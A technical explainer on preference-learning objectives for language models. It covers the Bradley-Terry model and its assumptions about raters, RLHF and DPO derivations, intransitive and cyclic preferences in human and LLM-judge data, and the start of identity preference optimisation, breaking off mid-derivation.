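# Preference-learning objectives beyond the Bradley-Terry model: what each assumes about human raters

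## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Preference learning trains a language model on human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what people pick. Much of the method's appeal is that these choices are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

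A training algorithm needs a number to maximise for each response, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of tournaments, derives one from people's votes. It assumes that every response has a single hidden score and that people's choices are noisy readings of the difference between two scores. This is quite a demanding theory of how people choose, and most of the newer training objectives start by rejecting some part of it.

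### How the comparisons come about

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually collect preference data. They give a prompt x to a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and sample two responses. A labeller says which is better. Each entry in the dataset contains the prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l.

Projects collect comparisons in different ways. In an early version, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of behaviour instead of text. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote each way, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely only on their own opinion, while other projects give labellers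 a rubric. Both kinds of judgment go into the same formula, although a verdict under a rubric measures something different from personal taste.

Each pair usually gets one vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four votes per pair but kept only one, chosen at random, in its training runs to imitate ordinary practice. A single vote cannot show whether the choice was close, so any information about the strength of a preference has to come from a model that links different pairs.

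The votes are also noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest. Individual raters also change their answers. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time, and only 17 times out of 29 when they had first called the difference slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the noise comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

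### From votes to scores

Write r(x, y) for the hidden score, or reward, of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model then states:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point in the gap multiplies A's odds of winning by e, about 2.72.

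In training, the scores are the unknowns, and developers choose them to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. With a gap of 1, a vote for A costs 0.31 and a vote for B costs 1.31. If 73 of 100 votes go to A, the total cost is lowest where σ of the gap equals 0.73, which is to say at a gap of log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. The general rule is that the best-fitting gap equals the log-odds of the votes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) derives it and shows that the ideal scores are then the true rewards, provided that Bradley-Terry holds in the first place.

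In practice, a neural network computes r, often the fine-tuned language model with a last layer that outputs one number. Votes on one pair therefore shift the scores of many other responses, which is how individual votes combine into a graded scale.

(An agreement rate of 73% is not the same thing as a preference of 73%. If every rater picks A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to p of about 84%, or a gap of about 1.6, if all pairs are equally hard.)

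### From scores to a policy

A language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight τ, which Rafailov and colleagues write as β, sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. The penalty is there because the learned reward is only accurate near the responses that people compared, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto one high-scoring answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 tutorial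 by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, still presents this sequence of reward model and penalised optimisation as the standard pipeline.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the objective for a single prompt into τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing in Z(x) depends on π, so the best available move is to bring the divergence to zero by setting π = π*.

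In the earlier example, if the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and almost always at τ = 0.1. If the reference policy produces A only 20% of the time and τ = 1, the optimal policy produces A about 40% of the time, so it still favours B, the answer that people like less.

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. RLHF gets around this by trial and error: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around it with algebra. Take the logarithm of the exact solution and solve for the reward:

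r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Substitute the rest into the maximum-likelihood loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π*, and the result is the DPO loss:

−log σ( τ log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − τ log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In the example with an even reference policy and τ = 1, a policy that produces A 73% of the time has log-ratios of 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, which differ by 1, the original reward gap. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, so training needs no separate scoring network and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as the older pipeline or better on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

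DPO still makes assumptions about raters. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that both DPO and standard RLHF replace pairwise preferences with pointwise scores. They also found that DPO can overfit, which motivated identity preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that DPO, like standard RLHF, does not specify whose preferences count.

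### Noisy utility and Boltzmann rationality

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item makes an impression on a person equal to its true strength plus a random error, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. He assumed the errors were Gaussian. Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928, for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available.

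*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects these derivations and many more. Thurstone's account yields Bradley-Terry exactly if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, since the difference of two independent Gumbel errors is logistic. One possible psychological interpretation is that an impression combines many small stimuli. If it is their average, its error is Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, its error is typically Gumbel. Using Bradley-Terry doesn't require accepting this interpretation, and Hamilton and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry and the Gaussian model usually fit data almost equally well.

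Work on AI often describes the same rater as "Boltzmann-rational". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) unifies many kinds of feedback using a version of this model in which a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward. With two options and β = 1, this is Bradley-Terry. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0, and the chance of error approaches zero as β grows. If two rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because only their product enters the formula, so standard practice is to fix one β for every person and question, as noted in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

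Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the description that assumes the least about a "satisficing" person, one whose choices come within some margin of the best reward on average. Calling raters "rational" therefore means that their mistakes become rarer as the reward gap between the options widens and follow no other pattern. A rater who is consistently misled by a confident tone violates this assumption, and a Bradley-Terry fit will count the tone as part of the reward. Some mistakes also don't become rarer as the gap widens. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better option at 95%, however large the gap.

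### Six assumptions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model and notes that they often fail in practice. Splitting these assumptions further is more useful here because different objectives drop different parts of them.

1. A scalar reward exists. For a given prompt, accuracy, tone, helpfulness and harm all collapse into one number per response.
2. Only the difference matters. Two excellent answers one point apart divide raters exactly as two poor answers one point apart do.
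3. The noise is logistic. The curve from gap to probability is σ, and no other.
4. Choices are transitive. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they tend to prefer A to C.
5. Raters are interchangeable. One reward function stands for everybody.
6. Errors are independent. One vote's error gives no information about the error in the next.

Transitivity follows from the scalar reward and the rising curve. It is listed separately because preferences can be transitive even when no scalar reward generates them.

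Treating raters as interchangeable leaves the meaning of the preference probability ambiguous. Azar and colleagues define P(y ≻ y') as an average over randomly drawn people, each of whom has a definite opinion. Under Boltzmann rationality, each person's choice is itself random. A figure of 73% could therefore mean that 73 people in 100 always prefer A, or that each of the 100 picks A 73% of the time. A dataset with one vote per pair would look the same in both cases.

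Pooling also distorts the scores. Suppose half the raters see a utility gap of +3 between A and B and the other half see a gap of −1, each with logistic noise. The average gap is 1, which would give A 73% of the votes. A's actual share is the average of σ(3) and σ(−1), or 61%, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.45. That is less than half the average gap, even though every rater follows the model. In the standard pipeline, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it, each annotator has a personal utility with Gumbel noise, and training fits one reward to the pooled votes.

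Independence matters because the loss adds up the votes as if each were new evidence. A hundred votes from one labeller who prefers long answers carry much less information than a hundred independent votes, but they have the same weight in the loss.

### Transitive preferences that do not fit

Since choices are probabilistic, transitivity needs a probabilistic definition. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A's win rate against C be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates.

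Bradley-Terry implies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C). The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as either. Because σ rises with the gap, A's win rate over C is at least as high as A's over B and B's over C. This argument requires only that σ is increasing and equals one half at zero, so it also applies to Thurstone's model. It also rules out Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

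Preferences can be transitive without fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. These rates satisfy strong transitivity because 75 exceeds 73. But Bradley-Terry requires the odds to multiply along the chain, so A should beat C with odds of 2.7 times 2.7, or about 7.3, which is 88% of the time. The observed odds are only 3. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit puts a score gap of 0.72 between A and B and between B and C, and predicts 67%, 67% and 81%. It ranks the three correctly but gets every probability wrong. Thurstone's model, which assumes Gaussian noise, has the same problem, since the two 73% rates would imply that A beats C 89% of the time.

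A different curve would fit that example, but *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives one that no curve can fit. A buyer compares four cars on comfort, but always prefers a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so on any single scale the gap from 1 to 2 must exceed the gap from 3 to 4. It follows that the gap from 1 to 3 must exceed the gap from 2 to 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 on fuel. The preferences are strongly transitive, yet no scalar reward can explain them. A rater who judges answers on style unless one contains a glaring error could easily behave the same way.

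Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choice, dating back to the 1950s, in which score-based models fit badly. One of those studies rejected every such model it tested but reported that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". None of this work involved language models, and a model that fits the probabilities poorly can still get the ranking right. But RLHF uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking, because exp(r/τ) turns those gaps directly into how often the policy gives each answer.

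### What the later objectives give up

Identity preference optimisation drops the logistic conversion of votes into rewards and maximises the probability of beating a fixed set of responses, so it needs no scalar reward behind the votes. Nash learning also needs no scalar reward, but it doesn't assume that preferences are transitive either, and it lets the opponent change along with the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely the two methods are related. Preference embeddings give each response a vector instead of a single score but keep the logistic curve. Objectives from prospect theory keep a scalar reward but assume that people weigh losses more than gains, while regret-based models change the quantity that people compare. Noise-corrected losses allow some votes to be errors regardless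 of the gap between the responses, and related methods drop the assumption that raters are interchangeable. Safe RLHF keeps the Bradley-Terry model mostly unchanged and uses it twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

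## Cyclic preferences and what a Bradley-Terry fit makes of them

Three people rank three answers to the same prompt. One ranks them y3 > y1 > y2, another y2 > y3 > y1, and the third y1 > y2 > y3. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. The group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle in which every link has a probability of 2/3. No scores can reproduce it, because y1 would have to score higher than y2, y2 higher than y3, and y3 higher than y1.

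How much this matters depends on how often such cycles occur in real feedback, and on what Bradley-Terry training does with them.

### Cycles in people's choices

A single person can also choose in a cycle. Suppose a rater picks the more readable of two answers unless the other is clearly more accurate. Take three answers, each slightly more accurate and slightly less readable than the one before. The rater picks the first over the second and the second over the third because they are easier to read, but the third over the first because the two small gains in accuracy add up to a clear difference.

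The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969, and statisticians have since developed tests for them. Most of these tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that such a test can fail to find that evidence simply because there were too few votes. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the data can rule that out.

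Suppose three answers have a clear order and the better one wins 60% of the votes in every pair. By Toyoda's formula, it takes about 105 votes per pair to establish weak transitivity at the 5% level, or about 420 if the better answer wins 55% of the votes. Preference datasets usually have one vote per pair, which is too few to tell whether preferences among any particular set of answers are transitive.

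On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) tabulates win rates between models in four sets of Arena votes (text, images, vision and search) and three other public datasets. Strong transitivity failed in all seven datasets and weak transitivity in four. But every dataset had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat each of the others more than half the time.

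The violations are often tiny. Among eight image generators, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time. It takes about 2,500 votes on a pair for a 52% share to be two standard errors from an even split, and about 10,000 for a 51% share. Gharat and colleagues do not test whether the cycles could be due to chance, and in the three additional datasets they included even pairs of models that had been compared only once. The leading image generator, by contrast, beat every rival at least 60% of the time.

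These win rates are also hard to interpret because they pool many prompts, and differences between prompts can produce a cycle just as differences between the three raters can. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and another at history, their overall win rates could form a cycle even if everyone agreed about every individual answer. A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, so a cycle between models is only indirect evidence of the cycles that would cause problems for it.

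### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Developers also use language models as judges to evaluate other models and label training data. Asking a judge about all three pairs in a triple is easy, so the evidence about cyclic preferences is more direct for these models.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges, having them compare three other models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it was judging, and the rate was highest when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two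 of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic, so the weaker judge did little better than chance on this measure.

Most cyclic preferences disappeared with averaging. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models and found no cycles between models when they averaged its preferences over all instructions. A few appeared when they showed it each pair only once, in random order, which suggests that a bias toward whichever answer comes first (or second) contributes to the cycles.

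Somewhat newer AI judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but the violation rates it reports are for AI judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The rates exclude triples in which one answer won both of its first two comparisons, so they aren't directly comparable with those for AlpacaEval. Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini-2.5 had more than three times GPT-4o's violation rate but agreed with the human choice almost as often (68% of the time, against 69%).

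In the most thorough test, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young had seven open-weight models compare every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly.

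They measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 65% counts as a shortfall of five percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over triples and compared it with simulations in which a single ranking plus noise generated the choices. With wording and order held fixed, the excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas), and it was statistically significant in every case. The simulations rely on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the larger excesses are more convincing than the smallest. A shortfall can occur without a cycle, but some of the preferences were cyclic. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete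 rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model's choices mix several consistent rankings, much as the three raters' votes do. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking. The mixture also appeared on questions of fact, so it need not reflect conflicting values. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the size of 50 cities, Denver was third largest in some rankings and 41st in the most common one.

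They fitted the same model to human votes on the car dilemmas. The main ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. A lasting cycle requires groups with opposed rankings like these, but their presence doesn't show that the human majorities were cyclic.

### When no reward can represent the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study a weaker condition on rewards than Bradley-Terry. In each pair, the reward must score the response the majority prefers higher, by any margin. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

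The opening example shows why no reward can represent a cycle. Conversely, if there are no cycles, we can construct a reward. We start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The chain can never return to an earlier response, since that would be a cycle, so it must end at one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

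Checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Take a cycle of four or more responses in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and so on. If y3 beats y1, then y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle of three. If y1 beats y3, dropping y2 leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the step eventually produces a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many responses. A panel of m raters, with m at least 3, ranks n responses, and the probability of at least one cycle is at least

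1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. They show this for raters who choose rankings completely at random and for the more realistic Luce model, in which response i has a weight λ_i between fixed bounds. Each rater fills a ranking from the top, picking the next response with probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. The authors conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences "with high probability".

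That conclusion is too strong, because the Luce model is itself a Bradley-Terry model. Take any two responses i and j. Whichever others a rater has already placed, the odds that i comes out before j are λ_i to λ_j. A randomly drawn rater therefore prefers i to j with probability

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j) = σ(log λ_i − log λ_j)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log λ. The theorem's population has no cycles, and a reward model could represent it perfectly. The cycles exist only among the m raters who happen to be on the panel.

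Suppose 52% of the population prefers one response to another. A panel of three will have the opposite majority 47% of the time, a panel of 1,001 about 10% of the time, and a panel of 10,001 almost never. With enough responses, some pairs will be nearly tied, and a panel of fixed size will reverse the population's majority on some of them in a way that forms a cycle. This is why the constants in the Luce version depend on m. They don't depend on m when every ranking is equally likely, but in that case every pair is exactly tied in the population, and each majority is a coin toss however large the panel.

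The criterion of "at least one cycle" is also easy to meet. When three raters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Fifty responses contain 19,600 triples, so at least one cycle is nearly certain, even though about 94% of the triples are free of cycles on average.

Cycles among near-ties do little harm. In an example from Liu and colleagues, y1 beats y2 51% of the time, y2 beats y3 51% of the time, and y3 beats y1 54% of the time, while y4 beats each of them between 51% and 53% of the time. No reward can match all of these majorities, but one can still rank y4 first. Ranking a pair against a 51% majority means matching the preferences of 49 people in 100 instead of 51.

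In the opening example, by contrast, if the population consists of three equal camps with those three rankings, the cycle remains however many people vote. Whichever answer a model gives, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses lead to a cycle. Real populations need not be spread evenly over those possibilities, so the figure mainly shows that lasting cycles don't require an unlikely coincidence. None of the human data above shows how common lasting cycles are among answers to a single prompt.

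### What the fit returns

A Bradley-Terry model can be trained even when no reward function fits the preferences exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, up to a constant, the training loss is proportional to the average KL divergence between the true preference probability for each pair and the fitted one, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, and the choice of pairs determines how closeness is measured.

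The ranking that results follows from a short calculation. Let p_ij be the true probability that response i beats response j, and w_ij the share of comparisons between them. Assume that the reward model can give every response any score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward r_i is zero, which gives

Σ_j w_ij [p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)] = 0

If all pairs appear equally often, the weights cancel, and each response's fitted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate. A response with a higher reward always has a higher fitted average, because σ increases with the reward gap. So Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate, whatever the true preferences are.

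In the three-rater cycle, each response wins 2/3 of the time against one opponent and 1/3 against the other, for an average of 1/2. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual votes split two to one. A policy trained on those rewards stays exactly at the reference policy, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

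Even without cycles, the fit can put the responses in the wrong order, but strong transitivity guarantees the right one. If A beats B, strong transitivity implies that A does at least as well as B against every other response, so A has the higher average win rate. The guarantee holds even if the true curve from reward gaps to probabilities isn't logistic, or if no such curve exists, as in the four-car example in the previous section.

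A Bradley-Terry fit can get the majority order wrong even when preferences are weakly transitive. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. This could happen if B is precise enough to reveal a mistake in C, while A is too vague to reveal it. The majority order is A, B, C, with no cycle. But A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 67.5%, so the fit ranks B first. It puts B's reward 0.36 above A's and predicts that B will beat A 59% of the time, although A wins 55% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 97% of the time.

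This kind of reversal also occurs in the human votes. Six of the seven datasets that Gharat and colleagues examined contained a pair in which the model that most people preferred did not have the higher average win rate. In a mild example from the image generators, C beat B 51% of the time but averaged 52.9% against all seven rivals, while B averaged 53.7%. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry would rank B above D and D above C, overriding C's majority over B, the narrowest in the cycle.

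Averaging over opponents can also be useful. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline, and Xu and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. They compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. An average over many opponents is sensible for ranking models, but it is less obviously what people want from a model that answers their questions.

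### The choice of pairs

So far every pair has appeared equally often. Now suppose that the three camps vote only on y1 against y2 and on y2 against y3. Bradley-Terry fits these votes perfectly, with a gap of log 2, or 0.69, between y1 and y2 and the same gap between y2 and y3. It then predicts that y1 beats y3 80% of the time, although y1 would win only 33% of the time. The choice of which pair to leave out determines which response ranks first.

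A milder imbalance has the same effect on a smaller scale. If raters compare y3 and y1 half as often as the other pairs, the fit still ranks y1 first, with rewards of about 0.17, 0 and −0.17, and predicts that y1 beats y3 58% of the time.

In practice, developers often sample both responses from the same model. The frequency of a pair is then proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities under that model, and the condition above becomes

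Σ_j π(y_j) [p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)] = 0

where π is the model that generated the data. By the same argument as before, the fit now ranks responses by their win rate against an opponent drawn from π.

The ranking can therefore change when the model changes, even if every rater's opinion stays the same. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats B, and B beats C by a wide margin. If the model produces all three equally often, B wins 62% of the time against a random opponent (counting a meeting with itself as half a win) and A wins 53%, so B ranks first. If the model improves, so that it produces C only 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, A wins 53% and B wins 52%, so A ranks first.

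Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry describes the data exactly whenever the winner and the loser of each pair are drawn independently, given the prompt. Developers can meet this condition by, for example, taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how often a response appears as a winner relative to how often it appears as a loser. A perfect fit to such data doesn't show that raters have internal scores for responses, or even that anyone compared the responses.

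Reward models are also trained on much sparser data than these examples suggest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts Chatbot Arena, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with typical reward modelling, where N responses appear in only N/2 comparisons. Each response is then compared with only one other, so no cycle can appear in the data. The network has to generalise from features that responses share, so it is better to think of y1, y2 and y3 as kinds of answer, such as brief, thorough and cautious ones. The exact results above then hold only approximately, because the network can't set each response's score independently.

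### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry by arguing that a reward model used to pick the best of several sampled answers only has to rank them correctly. It doesn't need accurate probabilities, and any increasing transformation of the true reward would work equally well. They call this order consistency.

Sun and colleagues assume that a true reward exists and that labellers are more likely to choose correctly as the gap in true reward widens. This probability can increase with the gap in any way, so the noise need not be logistic. Under these assumptions preferences are strongly transitive, so the result about average win rates supports the defence. With balanced comparisons, Bradley-Terry recovers the true order even if its probabilities are wrong. They also propose a simpler alternative, a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether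 it won its comparison. This estimates the average win rate directly, so with balanced data it should produce the same ranking.

Their formal guarantee is harder to satisfy because it requires a reward model that agrees with the labels on more than 85% of pairs, and on far more than that to cover nearly all cases. Label noise limits how accurately any reward model can predict the labels, and the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

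More fundamentally, the defence relies on the kind of true reward that Sun and colleagues assume, and no such reward exists in the cases at issue here. In a lasting cycle, there is no right order to recover. If preferences are only weakly transitive, there is an order that matches every majority, but Bradley-Terry can get that order wrong.

The order of the rewards is also not enough for the standard RLHF objective, because the exact solution that Zeng and colleagues present depends on the gaps between them. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same order but give 49%, 44% and 7%.

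The size of the reward gaps matters less as τ shrinks, because the policy concentrates on whichever response has the highest reward. That helps if the top response is the right one, but it also magnifies the effects of accidents in data collection. In the three-camp cycle, if y3 and y1 are compared half as often as the other pairs, y1's reward exceeds y2's by only 0.17. At τ = 0.1, a policy that started out uniform then produces y1 about 82% of the time and y3 about 3% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer y3 to y1. The equilibrium policy that Nash learning aims for would produce each response a third of the time.

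## Identity preference optimisation

In standard RLHF, the gaps between rewards determine how far the policy moves, and a Bradley-Terry fit sets each gap to the log-odds of the votes. Log-odds have no upper limit, so if every recorded vote on a pair goes the same way, the best-fitting gap is infinite and no KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by using the vote shares directly instead of their log-odds. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived it from a general objective that also covers RLHF and DPO.

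### A general objective

Let μ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the general objective is to maximise

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the policy π produces y, μ produces the opponent y', and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Azar and colleagues call this ΨPO. The choice of Ψ determines how much a given win rate is worth. The exact solution has the same form as in RLHF:

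π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over opponents y' drawn from μ

So g takes the place of the reward. Let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) equals r(y) − r(y'), and g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward of the opponents. That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect the policy. The objective therefore reduces to the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same solution.

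If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, DPO and RLHF still have the same optimal policy, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. But that policy can differ from the one for ΨPO with log-odds, because DPO and RLHF fit one set of scores to all the votes, while ΨPO averages the log-odds of each pair.

### When a preference looks certain

When Ψ is the log-odds, raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The objective therefore rewards the second change more than five times as much, although the win rate rises by less. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so if everyone prefers y to y', the optimal policy never produces y', whatever the value of τ.

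A small sample of votes is often unanimous even though real preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three votes will all agree 52% of the time. With one vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that when each prompt has two responses and one label, the policy that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference policy.

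Collecting more votes per prompt usually makes a finite Bradley-Terry fit possible. Such a fit exists if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, where a single vote for one response over another counts as a win. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of votes in OpenAI's CoVal dataset meet this condition.

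Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF also overfits less than DPO because its reward model is a separate network whose rewards never become infinite. Because this network doesn't fit the votes perfectly, the policy stays close to the reference. DPO has no reward model to underfit, so it relies on developers stopping training early. Hu and his co-authors agree that limits of this kind are why models trained with DPO still resemble their reference policies in practice, but they prove that such limits can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small simulation with a penalty on large policy values, the two methods' policies moved further apart as the penalty grew.

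### Deriving the squared loss

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function. Now g(y) is simply the average win rate of y against μ, which we can write as p(y), and the optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/τ)

Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can change by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). The KL penalty therefore still constrains the policy even when the votes are unanimous.

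Developers could estimate p(y) with a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on the votes, as DPO's does. They start by comparing two responses under the optimal policy. Let

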